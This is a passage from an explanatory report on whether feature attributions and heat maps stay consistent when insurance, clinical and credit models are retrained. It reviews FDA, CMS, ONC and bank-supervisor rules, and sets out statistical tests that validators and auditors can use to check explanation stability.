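For example, if a policy's predicted cost varies by £60 with one network, it would still vary by about £13 when averaged over 20 networks, and by £3 over 400. An actuary who checked only the portfolio could be satisfied with 20 networks, although some customers' premiums would still depend noticeably on chance. Using 400 networks is impractical, so Richman and Wüthrich trained two models to imitate the average, one of which used the variation between networks as a weight. Both came close to the average, with only a small loss of accuracy.

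These results concern premiums and cannot be converted into a rate at which reasons change. The customer from the earlier table shows why. Suppose the insurer retrains the first-year model with two new seeds:

| Model | Driving history | Vehicle type | Location | Other | Premium | Stated impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +£80 | +£60 | -£40 | +£20 | £620 | 40%, 30%, 20% |
| New seed A | +£60 | +£80 | -£40 | +£20 | £620 | 30%, 40%, 20% |
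| New seed B | +£120 | +£90 | -£60 | +£30 | £680 | 40%, 30%, 20% |

With seed A, the premium stays the same but the main reason changes from driving history to vehicle type. With seed B, the customer pays £60 more and gets the same explanation. A supervisor would need to compare both the premiums and the stated percentages to detect both changes.

The two kinds of variation also harm customers differently. Under seed B, the customer loses £60 whether or not they read the explanation. Under seed A, the harm depends on how they act on the explanation, such as by replacing a car because the insurer named it as the main reason for the price. EIOPA's annex includes a fairness measure under which people with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same product. An insurer could use that principle to question the £60 difference, but not to identify the problem under seed A, where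 the price has not changed.

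## What do healthcare rules require, and do medical explanations meet them?

US healthcare rules treat software that advises a clinician differently from software that helps decide whether an insurer will pay. The rules for clinical advice mainly concern whether the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and a developer may be able to satisfy this without feature attributions. In payment decisions, most insurers under federal rules must give a specific reason when they refuse a request. Neither set of rules requires an explanation to stay the same after retraining, although Medicare's regulator bars private plans from using AI to shift their coverage criteria over time.

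### Which clinical tools the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
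3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These criteria are law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them but does not bind developers.

Its examples show that urgency can affect whether the FDA treats software as a device. One tool predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would treat it as a device. Software that warns of a patient's deterioration over the next day is therefore probably a device too. So is any software that analyses X-rays, which means the heat maps discussed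 below come from the kind of product the FDA regulates.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's expectation that tools give a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules for a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. More of these tools can therefore reach clinicians without FDA review, which makes the fourth criterion more important.

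### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the tool is for, and which patients it suits
- which inputs it needs, and why they are relevant
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the study results
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

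The last item comes closest to a local explanation. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This is easy for a tool that follows a guideline, but a boosted-tree model is not based on one. Its developer could show SHAP values, but the FDA does not ask for them and sets no standard for their accuracy.

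If retraining changed the main factor given for a patient's risk from blood pressure to kidney function but left the estimated risk the same, the developer could still have followed all of the recommendations for both versions. A clinician could review each version's inputs, training data and validation results and still not know that the stated reason depended on the training run.

The guidance is stricter about urgent decisions. The FDA considers that a clinician facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its explanations are. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which increases under time pressure. According to The National Law Review, the 2026 version added specific language on urgency and how automated the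 software is.

### Planned retraining

In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published a separate set of principles for device makers, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. It advises makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, so a device with no available explanation can still follow the principles. It also encourages makers to tell users when a device changes, which would help a clinician who notices that an explanation lists different factors than it did last month.

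A maker normally needs new FDA authorisation for a significant change to a device, which would be slow for a model that is retrained often. Instead, the maker can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

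None of these parts is specifically about explanations. Suppose a plan lets a maker retrain its deterioration model every quarter, provided that the new version still detects at least 85% of patients who deteriorate and raises no more false alarms than before. The new version meets both conditions, so the update complies with the plan. But among 200 patients in one hospital who get the same risk category from both versions, the main factor in the explanation changes for 30 (15%).

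The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives makers a way to commit to rechecking explanations after updating a model, but it does not explicitly require explanations to match between versions. The case for rechecking is strong where the device displays explanations, because clinicians may rely on them and a test of predictive accuracy does not cover them. The maker would need to check whether the explanations are faithful to the new model and how often they differ from the old ones. If it reports only a change in accuracy, the hospital has to find out both of these things itself.

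The FDA does not regulate a tool as a device if it meets all four criteria, so its developer can retrain it without such a plan and without asking the agency.

### The end of federal model cards

In 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for electronic health records, adopted a rule, HTI-1, that gave hospitals another source of information about these tools. Since January 2025, certified record systems that supply predictive tools have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). People often call this set of attributes a model card.

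The attributes describe the tool in general. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, the source of funding, revision dates, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training data, all of which had to be available in plain language. A hospital could learn from this information that a sepsis model had a new version, but a clinician could not learn why the model flagged a particular patient or whether the old version would have given the same reason.

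HTI-1 also required developers to analyse risks in several areas, including reliability, robustness and "intelligibility". The intelligibility requirement was the closest thing hospitals had to a federal rule on explanations in these tools. A developer could reasonably have included changes after retraining in its analysis, but the rule did not require this.

Both requirements are about to end. In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the model cards and the risk management duty, along with the duty to keep them up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, but it still drops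 the model cards, as proposed.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. This seems the better argument, because those staff can compare versions and ask the developer questions, while a clinician at the bedside can't do much with a description of the training data.

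From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will generally have to ask for it in the contract. It could also ask for more than the old rule required, including a comparison of the reasons given before and after each update.

### Reasons for refusing to pay

Coverage decisions affect what patients pay and whether they get treatment. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before providing a service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates many of these decisions. From 2026, its *Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule* (2024) requires covered insurers to give the doctor a specific reason when they deny a request, whether it arrived electronically or by fax. The rule applies to private Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid, and plans on the federal insurance exchange, but not to requests for prescription drugs.

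Such a reason might be the coverage criterion that the patient did not meet, or the records that were missing. It concerns the insurer's rules and the patient's condition, and need not list a model's inputs. An insurer that wrote "our model's main factors were age and diagnosis" would give an accurate attribution but probably still break the rule, because the doctor could not tell which criterion the patient had not met.

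Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have also had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In a February 2024 memo, CMS confirmed that plans may use algorithms to help make these decisions. But a decision would not comply if the algorithm based it on a larger dataset instead of the patient's circumstances, and a plan can't end someone's nursing-home care just because software predicted a shorter stay.

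The memo also has implications for retraining. Plans may use internal coverage criteria only in limited circumstances and must publish them. CMS reasons that because the published criteria are fixed, a plan can't use AI to change them over time or to apply hidden ones. Suppose a model predicts that a patient needs 17 days in a nursing home, and a retrained version predicts 14. If the plan stopped paying after 14 days on that basis alone, the update would have changed the criterion without the plan publishing the change. This restriction is the closest any of these rules comes to a retraining requirement, but it applies only to the criteria. An insurer could satisfy it even if the explanation attached to the model's prediction changed completely.

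California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar rules to state-regulated health insurers. Only a physician or another qualified professional, not AI, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers' tools must account for the patient's individual circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must review the tools periodically to improve their accuracy and reliability, but the law sets no test for the consistency of explanations. Texas and Arizona have also restricted automated denials. State laws of this kind generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so many patients have only the federal protections.

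### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit about these decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

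The complaint alleges that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and it calls this the tool's error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and their outcomes are weak evidence about the other 998 cases, especially since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate does suggest a different problem, that hardly anyone challenges the reasons an insurer gives.

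In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them, but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The surviving claims therefore concern who made the decisions, and a court could resolve them without considering whether nH Predict's reasons were accurate or would have stayed the same after retraining.

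### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional, government-run Medicare has begun to use AI for prior authorisation too. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under a pilot called WISeR. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that private companies handle the reviews and can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

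*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. They include letters from CMS to four of the six companies during the first three months. According to Hanson, one company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days instead of the agreed three. Another had sent no decision letters. CMS told a third that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters.

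These failures are more basic than an unstable attribution, because patients can't contest a reason they never receive. The letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care, and the companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review, according to Nonalgorithmic, who cites press reports. If the clinicians looked only at the 38% that the AI had not approved, they approved 22 of every 38, or 58%. Unlike the figure in the nH Predict complaint, this rate does not depend on who chose to appeal. But it does not show that the AI was wrong in 58% of those cases, because some requests may have lacked documents that arrived later.

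Human review also means that the final reason for a decision can differ from the software's. If the AI flags a request because of the patient's age and a clinician denies it for lack of a scan, the denial letter should cite the missing scan. Retraining the AI would change that letter only if it affected the clinician's judgement or which cases the clinician saw.

### Heat maps after retraining

For medical images, an attribution usually takes the form of a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the prediction most. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight ways of producing these maps on chest X-rays. They asked four questions:

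- Does the map highlight the abnormality?
- Does it change when someone scrambles the network's internal weights?
- Do two separately trained networks of the same design produce similar maps?
- Do networks of two different designs?

All eight heat-map methods failed at least one test. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the maps scored between 0.02 and 0.22 for locating the abnormality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a network trained to outline it scored 0.40. The maps scored higher for pneumonia, between 0.16 and 0.52, but a network trained to locate it scored 0.60. Most of the methods were also less consistent between networks than the models trained to outline or locate the abnormality.

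The scrambling test detects a different fault, which is that a map hardly depends on what the network has learned. Scrambling the weights destroys that learning, so a faithful map should change a lot. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed on the pneumonia images. A map with this fault could look consistent after retraining because it barely responds to changes in the network, like a program that always prints "income, then debt".

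In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained networks of identical design on a large set of chest X-rays, varying only details such as the random seed or the order of the training images. On the paper's own measure, the networks' explanations were about 33% consistent on average. Explanations for kernel methods, an older family of models whose training is much less random, were 94% consistent. These percentages are not flip rates, so they can't be compared with the figures for credit models.

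Both studies are several years old, and neither tested products used in hospitals. But both examined retraining directly. A manufacturer that wants to show its current heat maps are better could repeat the same tests.

### Models that use patient records

Most clinical risk scores use tables of measurements, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, so the evidence from credit models is more relevant to them than the evidence from images. In the 2026 tests described earlier, retraining often changed the order of correlated features in several healthcare-related datasets. Many clinical measurements are correlated because they reflect the same illness. A patient in shock, for example, may have low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and high lactate.

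A swap between two such measurements may not matter much to a clinician who already suspects shock. It matters more if the reasons would lead to different care. For example, if a readmission model's main reason changes from poor kidney function to missed appointments between versions, a clinician might call the patient instead of changing their medicine.

A hospital's own model might produce more consistent explanations than models trained on small public datasets, because it is trained on many more records. But clinical records often have missing values, which might make its explanations less consistent.

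### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases included predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others included predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

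| AI predictions | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. The heat maps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have helped a little, but they were not a reliable safeguard.

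The kind of explanation can affect how much clinicians rely on a tool. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious region marked on the image, and others saw similar images from past patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked region were more accurate, at 92.8% compared with 85.3%. When it was wrong, both groups were far less accurate, at 23.6% for those who saw the marked region and 26.1% for those who saw similar images.

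SHAP also appears to be persuasive. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, studied a tool that advises on blood transfusion for surgery. They measured how far 63 doctors moved towards its advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. The average was 0.50 with the result alone, 0.61 with a SHAP plot, and 0.73 with a SHAP plot and a written clinical explanation. This movement helps only when the advice is right. If retraining the model can change the plot without changing the predicted risk, some of the doctors' added confidence depends on chance differences between training runs.

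These experiments used fixed models, so they can't show how clinicians react when explanations change after an update. They do suggest that perfectly consistent explanations would not be enough, because clinicians who saw explanations of a wrong prediction still mostly followed it.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that medicine should worry less about explanations, because current methods cannot tell a clinician whether to trust a particular prediction. A heat map may show that a network relied on the lower left lung, but not whether it used a sign of pneumonia or an irrelevant mark on the image. Clinicians tend to assume that it used the feature they would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation on varied patients as a more direct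 way to establish that a model is safe, and would keep explanations mainly for developers and auditors who are looking for faults.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it was effective.

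*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model's developer had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for separating patients with sepsis from others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers found a score of 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A list of plausible factors beside each alert would not have revealed this poor performance.

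But validation can miss faults that an explanation reveals. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did do better in those records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern would predict well on the records but could do harm if a hospital relied on it to choose low-risk patients to send home. The researchers found the problem because they could read some of their models. This supports Rudin's view that, for important decisions, developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

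A more moderate reply is that the value of explanations depends on the setting. In *To Explain or Not to Explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) examined a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They concluded that whether it should explain its output depends on, among other things, how well developers have validated it, its role in the decision and who uses it. A dispatcher with seconds to act has little use for a list of the factors behind the output, but someone investigating a missed cardiac arrest may need one.

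Retraining also complicates the case for relying on validation, because a study of last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's. Change control plans address this by requiring tests of each new version. For tools outside the FDA's authority, hospitals will have to obtain the evidence themselves, and HTI-5 is about to remove developers' federal duty to supply it, which weakens the case for relying on validation.

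For clinical support, Ghassemi and colleagues seem right that a hospital should not accept an attractive explanation in place of evidence that the model works on its own patients. This argument does not apply to coverage decisions. A patient whose insurer has stopped paying for a nursing home needs to know which criterion they failed and what evidence would change the decision, and they cannot learn either from the model's average accuracy.

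## How can a validator or auditor test an explanation?

A validator can test an explanation by producing it repeatedly while changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed or the training records, and counting how often the reasons change. Most of these tests require retraining the model. A bank's own validators can usually do this, but outside auditors often can't. Supervisors expect banks to validate their models, but US guidance does not prescribe this kind of test.

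### What US bank supervisors ask for

A letter called SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on validating bank models for fifteen years. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 divides validation into checking a model's design, comparing its predictions with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. Interpretability comes up once, in the part on design, where the agencies note that "interpretability measures", or comparisons with other models, may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. The agencies do not define these measures or ask whether the results stay the same after retraining.

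The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly. A lender whose attributions led it to send false reasons to refused applicants could face action for breaking Regulation B rather than for ignoring the guidance.

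SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, so banks choose their own controls for it. If a bank scores applicants with boosted trees and uses a language model to write the letters, the guidance covers the trees but not the language model. Pratama and Tseng found the worst errors in the writing in the system they audited.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance and withdrew several older documents. According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the withdrawn documents include its handbook for examiners on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Seven months earlier, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as a rare example of explicit guidance on explainability. The handbook called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. US guidance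 on model risk therefore covers explanations less fully than it did in 2025. In April the agencies also said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### Guidance in other countries

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing model risk. It applies to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it excludes many smaller lenders. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the regulator treats a lack of explainability as adding to a model's complexity, and that complex models generally need closer validation. They find it somewhat ironic that such guidelines make explainability most important for the models that lack it.

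Canada is adding guidance on explainability while the US removes it. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, applies to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. In a 2023 draft, OSFI already expected validators to make sure that the people who rely on a model can understand it. When firms asked for more detail, OSFI added guidance on explainability for every stage of a model's life. It published the final version in September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*.

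Pérez-Cruz and colleagues leave the European Central Bank's guide to internal models out of their comparison because it simply implements international standards for calculating how much capital a bank must hold. A lender could meet those standards without checking what it tells refused applicants. In the guidelines they did review, from five countries, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also found no explicit coverage of a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect.

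### Why explanations are hard to validate

A bank can check a predicted default rate against the loans that default, but it has no later event to check whether income or debt was the real reason for a refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this lack of ground truth among the limits of explanation methods and note that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

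The paper also suggests that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls slightly short of their explainability standards if it clearly outperforms simpler ones. As a safeguard, the firm might have to carry out "frequent stability/repeatability testing", some of it by third parties. This testing checks whether the model's outputs stay consistent under varying conditions, so a firm could pass without testing its explanations. The paper does not propose testing the explanations too, although that would make sense because these waivers are for models that are hard to explain.

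Although there is no ground truth for the main reason, a validator can still catch some errors:

- SHAP values should add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline.
- With the common version of SHAP, an input that the model never uses should get zero.
- A counterfactual should produce the promised decision when the validator runs it through the model.
- The sentences in a letter should match the signs and order of the attributions.

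The validator can also run the explanation software on a small artificial model, such as the four-group loan table, for which anyone can work out the right values by hand. Conti and colleagues checked their own measure similarly, using synthetic data in which they knew each feature's importance. These checks can reveal faulty software or a misleading letter, but they can't show which baseline the bank should have chosen.

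### Changing one thing at a time

A validator can then test consistency with five comparisons:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a changed reason points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | The explanation method's random sampling | The trained model | Explainer noise |
| Seed | The random seed used in training | Training records and settings | Randomness in training |
| Resampling | Which of the old records the model trains on | Seed and settings | Chance in which borrowers were in the data |
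| Next period | The old records are replaced with new ones | Settings | Chance, or a real change in borrowers |
| Model class | The kind of model | Training records | The bank's choice of model |

Every test should use the same applicants, attribution method and baseline population. The validator should also separate out applicants whose decision changes.

The explainer test should come first, because explainer noise can inflate the results of all the others. The neural network experiment on breast cancer data, from *The Attribution Impossibility*, included such a test. Each run on the fixed network drew new reference records for SHAP, and using more records reduced the noise:

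| What changed | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reference records, redrawn each time | 47 of 435 (11%) | 3% |
| 200 reference records, redrawn each time | 18 of 435 (4%) | 2% |
| The network | 380 of 435 (87%) | 28% |

Two highly correlated measures of tumour size never changed order while the network was fixed, but had a flip rate of 40% across networks. The reference records also serve as the baseline, so part of what the paper calls noise comes from the baseline changing slightly on each run. A bank can remove that part by always using the same reference records.

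When training involves no random sampling, every seed produces the same model, so passing the seed test is falsely reassuring. The resampling test covers this case.

Comparing models trained on different samples of the old records also helps to interpret the next-period test. Suppose two such models give the same main reason for 85% of refused applicants. If the old model and the updated one agree for 83%, chance could explain nearly all the changes. If they agree for only 60%, the new records probably differ from the old ones, and the validator should find out how.

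The model-class test shows how far the reasons depend on the bank's choice of model class, though it does not measure retraining in the usual sense. SR 26-2 already suggests comparing a model with others, and a validator who compares their predictions could compare their explanations at the same time.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a bank retrains a model with five inputs. A refused applicant scores 0.20 both times and the baseline stays at 0.60, so each set of attributions adds up to -0.40:

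| Input | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | -0.17 | -0.13 |
| Debt | -0.15 | -0.18 |
| Missed payments | -0.06 | -0.03 |
| Time in job | -0.04 | -0.05 |
| Savings | +0.02 | -0.01 |

**Top-reason agreement** is the share of applicants for whom both models give the same main reason. This applicant counts as a disagreement because the main reason changes from income to debt.

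**Top-k overlap** is the share of the *k* main reasons that the two models have in common. Here it is 100% for the top two, 67% for the top three and 100% for the top four. A US notice listing four reasons would therefore list the same ones, while a letter giving only one would change. Overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Two random lists of *k* reasons drawn from *n* inputs share *k/n* of their entries on average, so lists of four would overlap by 80% by chance if the model had five inputs, but by only 10% if it had 40.

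**Rank agreement** compares the whole order of the features. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Two of the ten pairs change order here (income with debt, and missed payments with time in job), so tau is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. In the breast cancer data, two retrained XGBoost models ordered about 37 of the 435 pairs differently on average, a tau of 0.83.

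**Sign agreement** is the share of inputs whose attributions have the same sign in both models. It is 80% here because savings helped the applicant in the original model but counted slightly against them in the retrained one. A sign change matters little when the attributions are near zero, as in this example, but it is serious when they are large, because a letter could then list something as counting against the applicant when it had been in their favour.

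Some researchers combine size and rank in a single score. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, weight each input by one divided by its rank, so that changes to the main reasons count most. With 20 inputs, the top five get 63.5% of the total weight, compared with 25% if all inputs counted equally. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i - \phi_i'|}{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i|}$$

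where *w* is the weight, φ is the original attribution and φ′ is the new one. A score of 1 means that nothing changed, and negative results count as 0. They designed it for small changes to an applicant's data under a fixed model, and average the change over many altered copies, but a validator could use the same formula after retraining.

The score for the applicant above is 0.74. Suppose another retrained model gives attributions of -0.23, -0.11, -0.05, -0.03 and +0.02. The score is lower, at 0.69, but the letter would stay the same because all five inputs keep their order and sign. A validator who wants to know whether letters change should measure that directly.

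For the explainer test, a validator could count the leading reasons whose spreads stay clearly apart, as Conti and colleagues do. The distance between two spreads runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two bell curves of the same width, it is 0.23 when their centres are a third of a standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two standard deviations apart. The validator should choose how much distance is enough before seeing the results.

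### How many models to train

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a statistical test for whether one input is more important than another. The validator trains *M* models and records the difference between the two attributions in each. If the average difference is *D* and its standard deviation across models is σ, then

$$Z = \frac{|D|}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

A value of 1.96 or more is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have a two-thirds chance of detecting a true average gap of Δ, the validator needs about (1.96 + 0.43)², or 5.7, times σ²/Δ² models. In the earlier flip-rate example with debt and income, Δ/σ was a third. The table shows the number of models needed for that gap, and for one three times as large:

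| Chance of detecting the gap | Δ/σ = 1/3 | Δ/σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 52 | 6 |
| 80% | 71 | 8 |
| 90% | 95 | 11 |

The paper's workflow starts with only five models, a step the paper describes as a fast screen with limited power. Five models also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so when two inputs are equally important on average, *Z* will exceed 1.96 about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

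Training this many boosted-tree models is often practical. In the paper's largest trial, training 20 models with 500 inputs and testing the pairs took under two and a half minutes, though a bank's data may be much larger.

A validator who can't retrain the model could use the paper's single-model screen, which flags two inputs if the model's trees use them about equally often. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. On two datasets with many more inputs, between a third and a half of its warnings were false. A warning is a good reason to ask for retraining, but a lack of warnings is weak evidence that the reasons are consistent.

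### A significant difference does not mean a consistent order

The paper treats a *Z* of 1.96 or more as showing that a pair's ranking is stable, with a flip rate of at most about 2.5%. This is a mistake. *Z* measures how certain the validator is about the average order, and it grows with the number of models even if the models disagree as often as before. By the paper's own formula, the flip rate is roughly

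$$\Phi\left(-\frac{Z}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

For a *Z* of exactly 1.96, this gives:

| Models trained | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 25 | 35% |
| 100 | 42% |

With 25 models, a validator can be fairly confident that debt matters more than income on average, even when about a third of the individual models put income first. *Z* would have to be about 9.8 for the flip rate to be as low as 2.5%.

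In the breast cancer results, about 170 of the 435 pairs were unstable, with a flip rate above 10%. The test flagged only 47 pairs, all of them unstable, so it missed around 120 others. A bank that used the test to approve its explanations would have passed most of the unstable pairs.

The average order helps describe what a kind of model tends to rely on. But each refusal letter comes from one model, so the validator needs the flip rate, which is the share of retrained models that reverse the order of two inputs. The simplest way to estimate it is to retrain the model many times and count the reversals. If 29 retrained models all rank the two inputs in the order the bank expected, the validator can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such models would reverse it. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 models without a reversal.

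To test the reasons given in refusal letters, the validator can retrain the model 20 times and calculate, for each new model, the share of refused applicants whose main reason differs from their main reason under the deployed model. Suppose the share averages 12%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then 4/√20, or about 0.9 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Testing more applicants can't replace retraining more models, because even a comparison of 10,000 refusals under the deployed model and one retrained model depends on a single retraining, which may have been unusual.

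### Are discrimination audits coin flips?

An auditor may use attributions to look for proxies for protected characteristics, such as zip code for race in US lending. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that if zip code and income are correlated and similarly important, the audit's result is "a coin flip". Zip code might rank third among the inputs in one training run and eighth in another.

Whether this is right depends on what the auditor is asking:

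| Question | Is the result a coin flip? |
|---|---|
| Does the deployed model rank zip code above income? | No. Auditors who use the same method and baseline will get the same answer, apart from explainer noise |
| Do models that the lender trains in this way usually rank zip code above income? | Yes, if the auditor has only one model and the two inputs are equally important on average |
| Does the deployed model refuse one group more often than another? | No. The auditor can compare the decisions without using attributions |

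Most audits concern the deployed model, because that model makes the decisions about people. The paper acknowledges in its discussion that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking. Its argument is a good reason not to rely on an earlier audit after the lender retrains the model, but it does not imply that the results of auditing the current model are random.

The theorem behind the claim is also too broad, because it counts two inputs as similar if the average gap between them is less than about two standard deviations. Near that limit, about 97% of models would rank the two inputs in the same order. Models split almost evenly on the order only when the average gap is close to zero.

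Ranking features by importance is a poor way to test whether a model relies on a proxy such as zip code. If retraining changes zip code's importance from 0.11 to 0.09 and income's from 0.09 to 0.11, their order reverses, but the model relies heavily on zip code both times. An auditor who checked whether zip code's importance was above 0.05 would reach the same conclusion about both models.

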